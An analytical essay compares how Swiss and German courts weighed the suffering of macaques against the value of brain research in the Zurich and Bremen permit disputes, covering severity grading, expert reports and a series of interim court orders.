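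The argument had some logic. The authority pointed out that Swiss law is very similar to German law, and that the burden on the animals varies less from case to case than the value of the research does. Zurich monkeys that had not earned enough liquid were also to get more some hours later, and the authority regarded Kreiter's regime as more restrictive. If judges had classed the milder Zurich regime as severe, Kreiter's could hardly be moderate.

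Verwaltungsgericht Bremen rejected this because the Swiss judges had not themselves classed the Zurich experiment as severe with the help of experts. The directorate had chosen that grade while the specialists disagreed, the cantonal court had let it stand, and the Swiss judges had then done the same. The Bremen judges added that courts in the two countries differ in how closely they review such decisions, and that the Zurich commission had opposed the experiment while the Bremen commission had recommended approval. They concluded that the ruling could not make up for the lack of a suitable expert assessment of Kreiter's own experiment.

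The point about who chose the grade is convincing, but the one about the commissions is weaker, because a commission's recommendation to approve a project does not show how severe its members thought the burden was.

Comparing the water regimes has another problem, which the judges did not mention. The Zurich specialists had disagreed over the head fixation, the chair and the concentration, not the water, so a milder water regime has little bearing on what raised the grade to severe.

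The two courts viewed the evidence similarly. The Swiss judges worked with "grade 3, possibly 2". The Bremen judges assume a burden that is at least moderate, because the EU directive lists surgical opening of the skull as moderate, and they have not ruled out that it is severe. The two scales are not identical, but both courts considered a burden between moderate and severe. The Swiss court let the Swiss authority's choice within that range stand, while the Bremen court has told the Bremen authority that its evidence does not yet support the upper end.

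### One experiment under both laws

Suppose the Zurich learning experiment came before a Swiss authority under the old ordinance and a German one under today's law. The facts are those of the 2006 application, which involved four rhesus monkeys and a distant hope of helping stroke patients. No court has made this comparison, and the German outcome is an estimate.

The experiment passes the early steps in both countries because it has a recognised purpose and the researchers cannot record single cells in this way without animals. Under German law, the permit also depends on whether another species would do. The two Zurich experts who supported the project had written that only humans and monkeys show this form of perceptual learning, which would help the researchers here. At this step, the monkeys' closeness to humans counts in favour of the permit.

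The Swiss judges rated the value of the research relatively low. A German court would start with the same expert opinions but without the Swiss ranking of purposes. It would treat the knowledge itself as the benefit, consider what use it might have and how far off that use was, and probably rate the value somewhat higher. It would be unlikely to call the project outstanding, since one of the two favourable experts had found it only "of some importance".

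The German result would then depend on the burden on the monkeys. If the court found, on sound expert evidence, that they would suffer severely and that this would last or recur, the experiment would need to be of outstanding importance and would almost certainly fail. If the burden was moderate, the court would do an ordinary weighing of that burden against a considerable gain in knowledge. The researchers would then have a good chance, though a worse one than Kreiter had in 2012, when the court rated his project much more highly. Unlike in Zurich, disagreement among specialists would not be enough for the court to treat the burden as severe.

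The Swiss result depends less on the grade. The circuits experiment was rejected even with grade 2, although it also involved many more monkeys and had a more distant goal. The learning case was decided after the grading, when the judges gave the burden extra weight because monkeys are so close to humans.

The German judges describe no equivalent step in their weighing. They accept that human reactions can help in judging the pain of closely related animals, but they warn against humanising an animal's needs. The Zurich directorate, by contrast, had judged the monkeys' stress much as it would judge human stress. A German authority could still argue that closeness to humans should count for more, but so far this argument has not succeeded in Bremen.

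Closer review by the Swiss courts might not have led to a permit for the learning experiment. Even if a Swiss court had examined the evidence itself and settled on grade 2, it would still have had to count the monkeys' closeness to humans against the experiment and give less weight to its benefits because clinical use was uncertain. With the same moderate grade, a German court would probably have granted the permit.

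## How much the monkeys suffer

The parties in both disputes argue about how much the macaques suffer, not whether they do. The Bremen administrative court (Verwaltungsgericht) treats it as undisputed that animals can show pain and suffering. In the Bremen case, Kreiter graded the suffering as low in 2008, the appeal court as moderate at most in 2012, and the health authority as severe to very severe in 2023, although the EU directive has no grade above severe. The Zurich judges worked with grade 3, possibly 2.

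The Bremen administrative court now rates the burden on the monkeys as at least moderate, based on the entry for opening the skull in Annex VIII, the directive's list of example procedures. The 2012 judges, who rated it at most moderate, ruled before Germany had implemented the directive, and the change was not based on any new finding about Kreiter's monkeys. Both ratings are correct if the burden is moderate, as Kreiter says it is. The authority replies that some other German states no longer grade comparable experiments as moderate.

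### What counts as suffering, and as evidence of it

German courts define pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with actual or potential tissue damage. Suffering covers lasting impairments of well-being other than pain. Harm is a change for the worse in an animal's usual condition that does not pass quickly, whether or not it hurts. Fear is an unpleasant emotional state in which an animal expects something very bad. Under these definitions, a sore wound would cause pain, thirst that goes beyond discomfort would be suffering, and a bolt in the skull would probably count as harm even if the monkey never felt it.

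Physical findings can be evidence of suffering, but the judges give particular weight to behaviour. An expert should compare the monkeys' behaviour with what is normal for their species, and must take account of how long the experiments last and how the burdens combine. Housing, training and the skill of the staff also count, because the experiment also affects the monkeys' lives outside the sessions.

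What happened to a monkey before it reached the laboratory generally does not count. The judges left out early separation from the mother because the German Primate Center in Göttingen, which supplies Kreiter's animals, is responsible for them until they reach his laboratory. The authority objected that a monkey with a bad start in life suffers more in an experiment. The judges answered that such an animal may have to be taken out of the experiment, and that they would assume Kreiter removes unstable monkeys unless something suggested otherwise.

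The severity grade depends on the worst effect that is likely, not merely possible, for at least one animal. This limits what most studies of laboratory monkeys can show about the grade, since a group can be well on average while one of its members is not.

### The expert who watched the monkeys

Before the 2023 refusal, the authority commissioned two reports on the burden. For one, a biologist and primate researcher observed the animals in the laboratory. She graded their burden as severe and gave the same rating to their lives before they arrived in Bremen.

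The Bremen Administrative Court refused to use any of her report in April 2024, because she was a managing director of an association that wants to abolish all animal experiments. German courts can reject an expert without finding actual bias if a reasonable person in the party's position would have objective grounds to doubt the expert's impartiality. The judges thought a reasonable person in Kreiter's position would fear that she had graded the burden as high as possible so that the project would fail the weighing.

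She signed the report on 12 August 2023 but became a managing director only in January 2024, so the judges had to explain in 2026 why her later job mattered. They thought she was unlikely to have changed her basic outlook within a few months. She had also previously worked for the association as a policy officer, and the German parliament's lobbying register listed her as one of the association's representatives in May 2023.

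The authority cited a Berlin ruling that an expert may hold a view on whether certain accidents can cause whiplash, even if the view helps one side. The judges distinguished a scientific opinion from opposition to parliament's decision to allow animal experiments. The authority also argued that her observations, at least, remained usable because nobody had found a mistake in them. The judges accepted that facts such as the size of an enclosure leave no room for interpretation. But her grading rested mainly on behaviour, which an observer has to interpret in order to record.

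This is a reasonable rule for experts appointed by a public authority, and the authority could easily have avoided the problem. Losing her report was still a serious setback, because the judges value evidence from behaviour most and hers was the only one of the authority's reports on the burden that was based on watching live monkeys. After April 2024 the authority had more than a year to send someone else to the laboratory, but it instead commissioned a longer report from its other expert and an examination of dead animals.

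### Adding up a monkey's burdens

The other expert was the state animal welfare officer, who advises on animal protection. She relied on records rather than a visit, scoring the burdens on each of 20 monkeys from Kreiter's earlier experiments. Kreiter supplied the records, especially the vets' notes.

She scored fluid control, the operations, work in the primate chair with the head fixed, and other anaesthesia and blood sampling. She started from the highest of these scores and added points where burdens accumulated, for example when fluid control continued throughout the working periods or a monkey had several operations. She added more for what she called basic burdens, such as the holder and chamber that stick out of the head and the scalp scars from the operations. A total of 1 to 2.5 points was mild, 3 to 6.5 moderate, and 7 or more severe.

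The table shows how this works for one monkey. All the points in it are invented.

| Step | What the assessor scores | Invented points |
|---|---|---|
| Single burdens | Operations | 6 |
| | Fluid control | 4 |
| | Head fixation and primate chair | 4 |
| | Other anaesthesia and blood samples | 2 |
| Starting point | The highest single score | 6 |
| Additions | Fluid control throughout the working periods | + 1 |
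| | Repeated operations | + 0.5 |
| | Permanent implants and scarred scalp | + 0.5 |
| Total | | 8 |

Each burden is moderate or mild, but the total is severe. If the assessor had given the operations 4.5 points instead of 6, the total would have been 6.5, which is moderate. The grade therefore depends on small differences in scores that nobody can measure directly.

The welfare officer concluded that the monkeys as a whole bore a severe cumulative burden. The method has since appeared in the journal *Discover Animals*, in *A new approach (CSA-Score) to assessing the cumulative overall stress load* (Helmig and Wenzel, 2024). Its four parts are the highest single load, simultaneous loads, successive loads, and a baseline load. Helmig and Wenzel expect it to reveal hidden burdens and lead to more realistic grades.

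The court's main objection rested on the Animal Welfare Act, which requires authorities to base their decisions on current scientific knowledge. The judges take this to mean findings that the great majority of specialists accept. In 2024 they could not tell from the welfare officer's report whether her method met that standard, how she had chosen the points, or why the "severe" category began at 7. She had also written that German scientists grade this kind of experiment as moderate and that permit authorities accept this. The judges expected her to explain in detail why she disagreed and to address the expert evidence behind the 2012 grading.

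She delivered a longer report in December 2024 and a further statement in September 2025. The Verwaltungsgericht Bremen then accepted that the method could contribute to science, but did not think a peer-reviewed article and some conference talks showed that specialists had adopted it. Some of the scoring also remained unclear. To score several operations together, she had borrowed a kind of weighted addition from the German rules for assessing disability in people. Those rules deal with impairments that exist at the same time, such as a bad hip and poor eyesight, whereas a monkey may have recovered from its first operation before it has the second. The rule arguably suits the permanent implants better than the operations.

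The welfare officer also relied on a leaflet by GV-SOLAS, the German-speaking countries' society for laboratory animal science, for the idea that three moderate burdens make a severe one. She had applied the leaflet to procedures, but the judges pointed out that it is about symptoms observed in the animal, for example in its breathing, coat or behaviour in the group.

Her method differs in the same way from the score sheets that laboratories already use. One example for macaques is the *General welfare assessment score sheet* (2022) from NC3Rs, the British centre that promotes alternatives to animal experiments. An observer rates signs such as the animal's response to people from 0 to 3, and adds a point for each 3 if there is more than one. A total of 10 to 14 out of 20 indicates suffering, and at 15 or more the observer should consider killing the animal. The monkey in the table might score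 0 on this sheet while grooming a companion on a day off, but its total of 8 on the other scale would stay the same. Observing an animal at one moment can miss years of strain, but adding up procedures can lead to a rating of severe for an animal that shows no sign of suffering.

### Is there an accepted way to add up burdens?

The welfare officer told the court that no suitable instrument for assessing cumulative burdens had existed when she wrote her first report, and that hers was the first to make them visible and comparable. Her claim was too strong, because *Refinement of welfare through development of a quantitative system*, an article from about the time when Britain began to require yearly data on actual severity, had already presented a way to record and assess the events in an individual animal's life. Its approach may not have suited the Bremen monkeys, but its existence supports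 the judges' complaint that she gave them no overview of the methods that specialists discuss.

There seems to be no agreed method for judging how much laboratory animals suffer. Nunamaker, Davis and colleagues surveyed laboratory animal professionals and found few resources to help them decide when an animal has endured enough. Thallmair, Duque-Correa and Heimann (2026), in *One size does not fit all*, warn that some published score sheets have fundamental flaws and recommend designing one for each experiment. Talbot, Tolba and Bleich (2026), in *Beyond single metrics*, describe a research group that is still working towards severity assessments based on better evidence.

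The court's demand for a broad consensus may therefore be impossible for any expert on cumulative burden to meet, including one who thinks the burden is moderate. The judges did not decide whether an accepted method exists. Their own minimum grade avoids the problem because it comes from the directive's list.

### Five dead monkeys

After the 2024 order, the authority also asked a pathologist what the remains of five monkeys from Kreiter's experiments could show about pain, suffering and harm. She described the operations and the resulting changes to the animals' heads, which neither side disputed. She wrote that these changes might have been painful, but that she could not tell whether they had been without clinical findings, observations of behaviour, information about the drugs the monkeys had received, and findings from outside the head. The judges concluded that her report could not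 support any grade.

Ärzte gegen Tierversuche, an association that opposes the experiments, cites similar evidence from Baden-Württemberg in its reply to the March 2026 order. It refers to internal official documents about Jara, a monkey used in brain research there. According to the association, Jara had about 20 drill holes in its skull, with matching puncture wounds and areas of inflammation in the brain, and the documents describe such injuries as unavoidable with the implant technique.

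If the account is accurate, Jara suffered harm in the legal sense, and other monkeys with the same kind of implant probably do too. The account is weaker evidence of pain. Brain tissue has no pain receptors, although the scalp and the membranes around the brain do, and inflammation can make an animal ill. We would need the information that the Bremen pathologist lacked to know what Jara felt. The association also says the court assumed the burden was at most moderate, but the court's order calls it at least moderate, which is compatible with the association's own view.

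### What studies of macaques have found

Research on fluid control gives some support to Kreiter's statement that his monkeys are never dehydrated. In 2016 Helen Gray and colleagues compared two fluid control routines with free access to water in rhesus macaques and found no difference in the blood measures that would show dehydration. The monkeys may still be thirsty, though. A body can keep its blood values normal by saving water, and the method works only because the monkey wants the liquid enough to earn it.

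Kreiter also has evidence on the combined effect of these burdens. In *Blood Analysis of Laboratory Macaca mulatta Used for Neuroscience Research*, Wegener, Oh and colleagues (2021) analysed blood samples from 15 years, along with vets' records, to see whether head implants, fluid control and laboratory procedures wore the animals down over time. They found no support for long-term, cumulative effects on health and well-being. Kreiter is a co-author, so a court would probably treat the article much like any other evidence from a party to the case, but that is no reason to dismiss it, since the data come from the kind of work in dispute. A more serious limit is that one can learn little about mood from blood values, or about the worst-off animal from a result for the whole group.

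A British project reached the opposite conclusion with different measures. *Multidisciplinary assessment of cumulative experience of laboratory macaques* (2023), a project summary from the Animal Welfare Research Network, reports evidence that macaques from long neuroscience experiments had negative "cumulative experience", meaning that the bad things that happened to them over their lives outweighed the good. The project used brain scans, hair loss and a behaviour called "inactive not alert", in which a monkey is awake and still but takes no interest in its surroundings. This finding does not translate into a grade under the directive.

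The two results could both be right, because a monkey may be physically healthy and still have a poor life. If they are, the Bremen court was right to emphasise behaviour, and the blood data are not enough to determine how much the monkeys suffer.

*Ethological scars* (Mason, Coleman and McCowan, 2026) gives more general support to the idea that burdens add up. It links the number and severity of negative events over the lifetimes of laboratory-housed rhesus macaques to abnormal repetitive behaviour, such as constant pacing. The welfare officer's method assumes something similar, but the study does not test her points, and it includes events from the animals' early years, which the Bremen judges mostly leave out. Faunalytics' *Lifetime Hardship Predicts Repetitive Behavior In Macaques*, a summary for animal advocates, notes that the researchers gave each of 12 stressors the same maximum weight,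 although some may be worse than others. About 40 per cent of the monkeys showed no repetitive behaviour, and many of these had above-average stress scores.

Disturbed behaviour is also common in laboratory monkeys, so it cannot be blamed on brain research without a comparison group. According to Horton (2026), *Euthanasia of a macaque with self-injurious behavior in a visual neuroscience laboratory*, 5 to 25 per cent of animals in primate centres injure themselves. An expert who saw a monkey in Bremen bite itself would still have to find out whether the experiment was the cause or captivity alone could explain it.

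Evidence on head fixation and the primate chair, which divided the Zurich specialists, is more limited. For *Choice-based severity scale (CSS)*, Cassidy, Treue and colleagues (2024) let three male rhesus macaques at the German Primate Center choose between doing a task in a typical neuroscience laboratory and doing it in their home cage, and varied the reward to see how much it took to change their choice. One monkey switched to the laboratory when the type of reward changed. The other two strongly preferred the cage whatever the reward.

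Three animals are too few for a general finding, and because they chose between whole settings, the result does not show the effect of the chair or the head holder alone. A preference for the cage also does not mean that the laboratory is a severe burden, just as most people would rather be at home than at work. But the method has an advantage over a table of points, because the monkey's own choices show how much reward offsets the burden. With more animals and separate tests of each procedure, it could help show how burdensome each one is.

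The UK government (2013) published a review of the cumulative severity of these procedures in primate neuroscience. A working group held expert meetings, sent out a questionnaire and visited laboratories, and its members and contributors disagreed on many points. The campaign group Animal Aid said the review defied common sense by claiming that several years of invasive brain research may cause a monkey no more suffering than a single procedure. Later work, such as the British welfare project and the study of repetitive behaviour, makes that claim harder to defend as a general rule, although neither shows how much worse the second or third year is than the first.

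### What a severe grade would change

Severe grades are unusual. Of the 1,456,562 animals used in German experiments in 2023, 3.5 per cent were in the severe class and 27.5 per cent in the moderate one, according to *Severity of animal experiments in 2023* (2024), a chart from the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR). A severe grade would count against Kreiter in the harm-benefit weighing. It could also trigger section 25 of the ordinance on laboratory animals, which requires the research to be of outstanding importance and, if lasting suffering cannot be relieved, to have a special permit.

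When parliament explained the older version, which took effect in 1987, it described the experiments covered as borderline situations that need a special ethical justification. In March 2026 the Bremen judges used this as a further argument that a moderate burden is not enough, because otherwise almost any longer experiment would be a borderline case.

The judges' reading of section 25 excludes experiments that are severe only because a moderate burden lasts a long time. This matters for the welfare officer's method, because she reached her severe grade partly by adding up burdens. If the court accepted her method but each burden on its own was still only moderate, the project would be severe, yet probably neither step of section 25 would apply to it.

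The authority's complaint is fair, since the distinction does not help a monkey that has lived with a moderate burden for years. But the judges were following the wording of the directive's ban. In 2012 the Higher Administrative Court had equated "considerable" with "severe" under the old law, without having to decide how to treat a severe grade that results from accumulated burden.

To use section 25 against Kreiter, the authority would therefore need evidence that one part of the experiment, such as the thirst, the head fixation or the weeks after an operation, is severe in itself for at least one monkey. For the strict second step, it would also have to show that nobody could relieve the suffering. That would be difficult for pain after surgery, which vets can treat with drugs. It might be easier for fluid control, because giving the monkeys free access to water would remove their reason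 to work.

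## How much the research is worth

Whatever grade the monkeys' burden receives, someone has to weigh it against the value of findings that do not exist yet.

### Why basic research is hard to weigh

Scientists cannot know in advance what an experiment will show, and any medical use of the result may come decades later, from other people. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded cells in the motor cortex of monkeys and showed that the direction of an arm movement can be worked out from the combined activity of many cells. In 2006 Leigh Hochberg and colleagues reported that a paralysed man with electrodes in his motor cortex had moved a computer cursor by intending to move his hand, a benefit that no permit authority could have counted in 1980.

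Such stories are a biased sample, because people tell them about research that succeeded. In 2003, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues took a fairer approach, starting with 101 articles from leading basic science journals of 1979 to 1983 whose authors saw a promising new treatment or preventive measure in their results. About 20 years later, regulators had licensed five of the discoveries for clinical use, and doctors widely used only one of them.

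A single basic research project has a small chance of producing a benefit that may be large, and the authority deciding on a permit cannot reliably estimate either the chance or the size of the benefit. It has to rely on what it can find out now, such as what a group has already discovered or how many steps remain before the work could help patients. The judges in the two disputes disagreed about which of these to count.

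### How the two courts measured value

The Swiss judges ranked health research above basic knowledge and gave the learning experiment less weight because its clinical use was uncertain, but they did not sharply separate basic from applied research. The Bundesgericht pointed out that some basic research is "pure" while some prepares the ground for particular applications.

The Bremen judges treat knowledge itself as the benefit of basic research, but they hold that nobody can weigh it without asking what it might be used for. In April 2024 the Verwaltungsgericht Bremen held that an authority must examine what uses of the expected knowledge are conceivable, how much they would matter and how much the project contributes to them. The authority must also consider what the project has found so far and how far off a practical use is, taking into account how long basic research usually takes. Because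 Kreiter was continuing an existing project, the judges also wanted to know how scientists worldwide rated it.

| | Zurich, 2009 | Bremen, 2024 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic and applied research | Health ranks above basic knowledge | No ranking |
| Clinical use | Not required, but adds weight | Some benefit must be possible, though not soon |
| Very uncertain clinical use | Reduces the weight of the knowledge | One factor among several |
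| Main evidence | Outside experts' view of the experiment | Expert reports that also cover publications, citations, funding and reputation |

The Zurich researchers admitted that the clinical use was very uncertain, and the judges cited this admission when they marked the project down. Researchers who promised more might have done better, so the Zurich method gives applicants a reason to overpromise. The Bremen method relies less on promises, since publications and grants already exist, but it favours established professors over newcomers. It also gives a lot of weight to the opinion of other scientists, who may rightly find a result important for their field even if it matters little to anyone else.

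### The expert reports on Kreiter's research

The most favourable report dates from May 2011, when the health authority was reconsidering the 2008 application and had asked an expert about the possible benefit to science and society. According to the 2012 appeal judgment's summary, quoted by Verwaltungsgericht Bremen, the expert found that Kreiter's results were highly regarded internationally and that his programme had been unique when he applied. He placed the German groups in the field among the best 10 per cent worldwide. He also expected the project to bring significant progress in understanding basic mental processes in healthy and sick people, and in developing new diagnostic methods and treatments. The appeal judges concluded that the project's importance was at least high, if not outstanding.

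A report of 1 December 2022 was narrower. The authority had asked the expert mainly about alternative methods, but also whether the findings would apply to people. He thought this highly probable because a macaque's brain is comparatively similar to a human one. He wrote that earlier basic research on primates had led to several successful clinical applications, and that studying Kreiter's questions would probably improve understanding of fundamental brain processes relevant to various clinical uses.

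Another expert whom the authority asked about alternatives was much more sceptical. He said that only 1.7 per cent of current papers on neuroscience and cognition use or mention primates, and concluded that it was hard to argue the research needed them. The judges replied in 2024 that this figure does not show whether other methods can answer Kreiter's particular questions. The expert also counted how often other scientists cite Kreiter in an average year, but the number means little because he did not compare it with anyone else's, and citation rates vary widely between fields. The judges found the whole report unusable because it was hard to follow and the expert had gone well beyond his brief, even recommending a refusal.

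In the German Animal Welfare Federation's *Scandalous decision allows monkey experiments in Bremen to continue*, its president Thomas Schröder complained that the court had dismissed reports questioning the benefit of the experiments. However, the authority asked an expert to assess the importance of the whole project only after the court order of April 2024. In October the expert rated its importance as low to medium at most. He thought that findings about how macaques see transfer poorly, or not at all, to other mental functions and to the human brain.

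### Why the 2024 report carried little weight

German courts normally trust a report that an authority commissioned more than one that a party to the case paid for. The authority must establish the facts objectively, including those that favour the applicant, and its experts are supposed to help it do that. In March 2026 the Verwaltungsgericht Bremen found that the 2024 report did not deserve this extra trust, mainly because of emails and drafts in the authority's file.

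On 19 July 2024, before he was hired, the expert told the authority that he had ethical concerns about studying general mental functions in living monkeys. He offered to write the report if the authority thought this attitude suitable. Three days later it thanked him for his assessment, which had met with "open ears", and then hired him. The judges thought the authority had in this way already told him what it expected.

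He sent an unsigned draft on 16 September, and a week later the authority replied that the draft was being very well received. In the file copy, someone, apparently at the authority, had highlighted passages including his ethical concerns, a section on replacing, reducing and refining animal experiments, and one on the characteristics of rhesus monkeys. On 13 October he submitted the signed version, explaining that he had rearranged the text without changing his assessment and had deleted every explicit reference to ethical concerns.

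The file contains no message asking for these cuts, but the judges thought an undocumented agreement was the obvious explanation. The highlighted passages might have gone beyond the expert's brief, and in April the judges had criticised an earlier expert for doing that. They got the impression that the authority had helped to shape the report to make it more persuasive, so they treated it more like a report from one of the parties. They added that the authority had approached only scientists from a list proposed by an association opposed to animal experiments. In an internal note of September 2023, officials had written that they had focused on involving organisations critical of such experiments, which would then feel heard and valued.

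The authority did not tell the expert about the reports of 2011 and 2022, so he never explained why he disagreed with them. The judges accepted that the passage of time might explain a different result on publications and citations. (They put the gap between the 2011 and 2024 reports at more than 15 years, although it was about 13.) Time could not so easily explain why one expert expected progress in treating brain diseases and the other did not.

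The authority had also asked him to consider Kreiter's outside funding but gave him no figures. He noted in his draft that they were missing, and they were still missing from the final version, where he wrote that he could say nothing definite about funding. The file does not show that the authority ever asked Kreiter for the information.

These criticisms concern how the report came about, and none shows that its conclusion is wrong. A scientist with ethical doubts can still judge correctly that a line of research has lost importance. The older reports do not settle the matter either, because one assessed a 2008 application and the other dealt with only part of the question. By March 2026 the court therefore had no reliable, up-to-date expert assessment of the whole project and left the question to the main proceedings. The lack of such an assessment was largely the authority's fault, since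 the 2021 reform had given it the power to examine the value of the research in full.

### What Kreiter's group found about attention

Each nerve cell in the visual cortex responds to a limited part of what the eye sees. Cells at later stages of processing combine signals from many earlier cells and so cover a larger area. A cell in area V4, one of these later stages, may therefore receive signals about two objects at once. If the monkey pays attention to one, the cell responds almost as if the other were not there. Kreiter's group has tried to find out how the cell selects the signals about the attended object.

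Groups of nerve cells often fire in a fast rhythm, the gamma rhythm, of very roughly 30 to 100 cycles per second. The cells are easier to excite at some points in the cycle than at others, so signals that arrive at the wrong point have little effect. Attention could select an object by bringing the receiving cells into step with the cells that respond to that object.

Taylor, Kreiter and colleagues reported an early sign of this in *Coherent oscillatory activity in monkey area V4 predicts successful allocation of attention* (2005). Rhythmic activity in V4 was related to whether a monkey directed its attention correctly. The better-known experiment is in *Switching neuronal inputs by differential modulations of gamma-band phase-coherence* (2012), by Grothe, Kreiter and colleagues. They showed two macaques a pair of small shapes and cued the animals to attend to one of them. Electrodes recorded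 activity in V4 and in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. The two shapes activated separate groups of cells in V1 but the same cells in V4. Activity in the V4 cells was synchronized with activity in the V1 group that responded to the attended shape, but hardly at all with activity in the other group.

This experiment required recording small groups of cells in two brain areas at the same time, which no scanner can do. Conrado Bosman, Pascal Fries and colleagues strengthened the finding by independently reporting a very similar pattern in macaques the same year.

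Being in step does not prove that the rhythm does the selecting, since something else could cause both the rhythm and the selection. Drebitz, Kreiter and colleagues tested this in *Nature Communications* in 2025. They used tiny electrical pulses to trigger a few extra nerve impulses in V2, an area that sends signals to V4. These impulses affected the V4 cells and the monkeys' behaviour only if they arrived at a favourable point in the rhythm.

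Neuroscientists still disagree about how much the gamma rhythm matters. Supratim Ray and John Maunsell showed in 2010 that its speed changes with the contrast of an image, so cells responding to different parts of one object can have rhythms of different speeds. This makes it harder for the rhythm to coordinate them. The taz credits Kreiter's group with contributing to a new, now accepted understanding of these processes. That may be too generous to the group's explanation, although other laboratories have confirmed some of the observations behind it.

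The taz also compares Kreiter's h-index over time. A scientist has an h-index of 32 if 32 of their papers have at least 32 citations each. Kreiter's was 8 in 2008, which the taz calls rather meagre, and has since reached 32, which it places at the lower end of the top class. An h-index can never fall, so some increase was to be expected over such a long period. The contrast between the low 2008 figure and the glowing 2011 report suggests that expert review and citation counts can lead to quite different assessments. By the Bremen court's criteria, the group has a solid record of peer-reviewed and partly replicated findings. An expert would have to compare the group with similar ones elsewhere to judge whether it is outstanding.

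### What came of the work on visual prostheses

Kreiter set up his institute purely for basic research. According to the taz, public pressure led the institute to give applications more thought. DRZE lists better treatment of epilepsy and the control of prostheses among the aims.

The most ambitious application is a visual prosthesis for blind people. A camera would turn a scene into patterns of electrical pulses, and electrodes would deliver these to the visual cortex, bypassing the eyes. The Bremen group has worked on this with partners in Lausanne and Montréal since 2013. The taz reports that the group has explained in peer-reviewed journals, including *Nature Communications*, why such a device can work. The findings on timing could plausibly help, because a pulse that reaches the next brain area at the wrong moment may not affect what the person sees.

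The taz does not mention any patient who has received a device from this project. Other groups are closer to that stage. In 2020 Xing Chen, Pieter Roelfsema and colleagues reported that two macaques with about 1,000 electrodes in their visual cortex could recognise letters produced by electrical stimulation alone. A year later Eduardo Fernández and colleagues described a blind woman who had 96 electrodes in her visual cortex for six months and could make out some simple shapes and letters. Research on monkeys was part of the preparation for such devices, but the Bremen group's contribution to them is still a prospect.

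### The Zurich researchers' record

The learning experiment never took place in the form the researchers had applied for, so it has no results to judge. The question behind it was unsettled. In 2001 Aniek Schoups, Guy Orban and colleagues found that cells in V1 changed in monkeys that practised judging the angle of lines. Other researchers found little change there, and in 2004 Tianming Yang and John Maunsell reported changes in V4. An experiment that measured several areas as the monkeys learned could have helped to explain these differences. This fits the two favourable experts' view that the experiment was of some importance, though hardly of the highest.

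The Institute of Neuroinformatics already had results from cats for the circuits experiment. In *A quantitative map of the circuit of cat primary visual cortex* (2004), Binzegger, Douglas and Martin reconstructed 39 nerve cells and nerve fibres in three dimensions and used them to estimate how many connections each type of cell makes with the others. The next step would have been to find out whether rats and monkeys have the same plan. The judges considered the programme's final theory very remote, but the map was a concrete result, so a single step could evidently be worth something on its own.

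### Do the results carry over to patients?

The association Ärzte gegen Tierversuche argues that the monkey brain experiments at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen have no proven value for human medicine. Its statement on them, *Stellungnahme zur angeblichen Notwendigkeit und Sinnhaftigkeit von Hirnversuchen an Affen*, also points to important differences in structure and function between human and monkey brains.

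Those differences matter more in some parts of the brain than in others. In 2004 Guy Orban, David Van Essen and Wim Vanduffel compared the visual areas of the two species and concluded that the early areas V1, V2 and V3 and a motion-processing area are much the same in both, but that differences become more and more apparent beyond them. Kreiter's experiments on attention compare V1 with V4, which lies just beyond the closely matched areas. The human brain may well use the same mechanism, but researchers have to check this in people.

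Supporters of primate research often point to Parkinson's disease. In 1990 Hagai Bergman, Thomas Wichmann and Mahlon DeLong showed that destroying a small structure deep in the brain, the subthalamic nucleus, relieved Parkinson-like symptoms in monkeys. Surgeons now routinely treat patients by stimulating the same structure with implanted electrodes. This shows that brain research on monkeys can help patients. It is weaker evidence for Kreiter's project, because DeLong's group was studying a model of a particular disease and already had a possible treatment in mind. The work on the motor cortex is a closer parallel because, like Kreiter's project, it began with a question about how healthy brains work.

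Ärzte gegen Tierversuche also accuses Kreiter's team of changing its account of the research's purpose. The association writes that the team sometimes stresses that nobody can demand a direct clinical use from basic research, and at other times stresses the relevance to human diseases. German law partly explains this, because applicants must show both an expected gain in knowledge and some possible benefit beyond it. The complaint is fair where a researcher uses the hope of a cure to win support, then invokes the freedom of basic research when asked for evidence. Under the Bremen court's criteria, an authority may examine a claim of medical benefit like any other part of the application, and may ask how the findings on attention would help someone with epilepsy, which steps are still missing and who is working on them.

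## Who bears the doubt while a case is undecided

In March 2026 the Bremen judges still had no reliable assessment of how much Kreiter's monkeys suffer or of what his research is worth, so they could not weigh one against the other. Until a full hearing of the evidence, the experiments would either continue or stop, and either choice could do damage that no later judgment would repair. The Bremen administrative court has issued six orders since November 2021, and each let the work continue.

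### The six orders

| Order | Did the judges decide the merits? | How long the work could continue |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2021 | No, stop-gap order | Until they decided the urgent application |
| 3 February 2022 | Yes, in urgent proceedings | Until a month after the authority's decision on the extension, at the latest 30 November 2022 |
| 24 November 2023 | No, stop-gap order | Until they decided the urgent application |
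| 17 April 2024 | No, balance of consequences | Until two months after Kreiter received the decision on his objection |
| 15 September 2025 | No, stop-gap order | Until they decided the urgent application |
| 2 March 2026 | No, balance of consequences | Until five months after the parties receive the judgment in the main case, unless the refusal becomes final earlier |

A stop-gap order keeps things as they are while the judges study an urgent application. Verwaltungsgericht Bremen (2021) named three conditions for such an order. The case must not be ready for a decision, the application must not be obviously hopeless, and the applicant must need the order to avoid being faced with accomplished facts. The judges examine the merits only far enough to rule out an obviously hopeless application.

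In July 2021 Kreiter asked for a one-year extension of his permit because the pandemic had delayed his work. The health authority had 40 working days to decide, or 55 at most, and it let the deadline of 30 September pass. In October it told him in general terms that it intended to refuse. It gave detailed reasons only on 16 November, in court, two weeks before his permit expired. Its file of almost 1,000 pages was incomplete when it first reached the judges. They found internal notes and emails in the file with arguments that the authority had to grant the extension despite the 2021 reform of the Animal Welfare Act. They got the impression that the authority was deliberately delaying its decision.

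The order of February 2022 is the only one of the six that rests on the merits. According to the Verwaltungsgericht Bremen's press release, *Eilantrag auf Fortführung von Tierversuchen an der Universität Bremen hat Erfolg* (2022), the old version of the Act still applied under transitional rules. Kreiter had given scientific reasons why no alternative existed and why his experiments were useful, and the judges found the authority's objections insufficient. The University of Bremen quoted them as finding that the health senator had "knowingly and unlawfully delayed" the decision. The university had applied alongside Kreiter, but the judges rejected its application as inadmissible because its own rights were not at stake.

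The authority then gave Kreiter a permit on 22 February 2022 and later extended it to 30 November 2023. He therefore had an ordinary permit for 21 months, and the experiments have depended on interim orders only since December 2023. The stop-gap order of November 2023 let him continue on the old permit's terms. The September 2025 order repeated the limits set in April 2024, which barred surgery on new monkeys.

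### Comparing two possible mistakes

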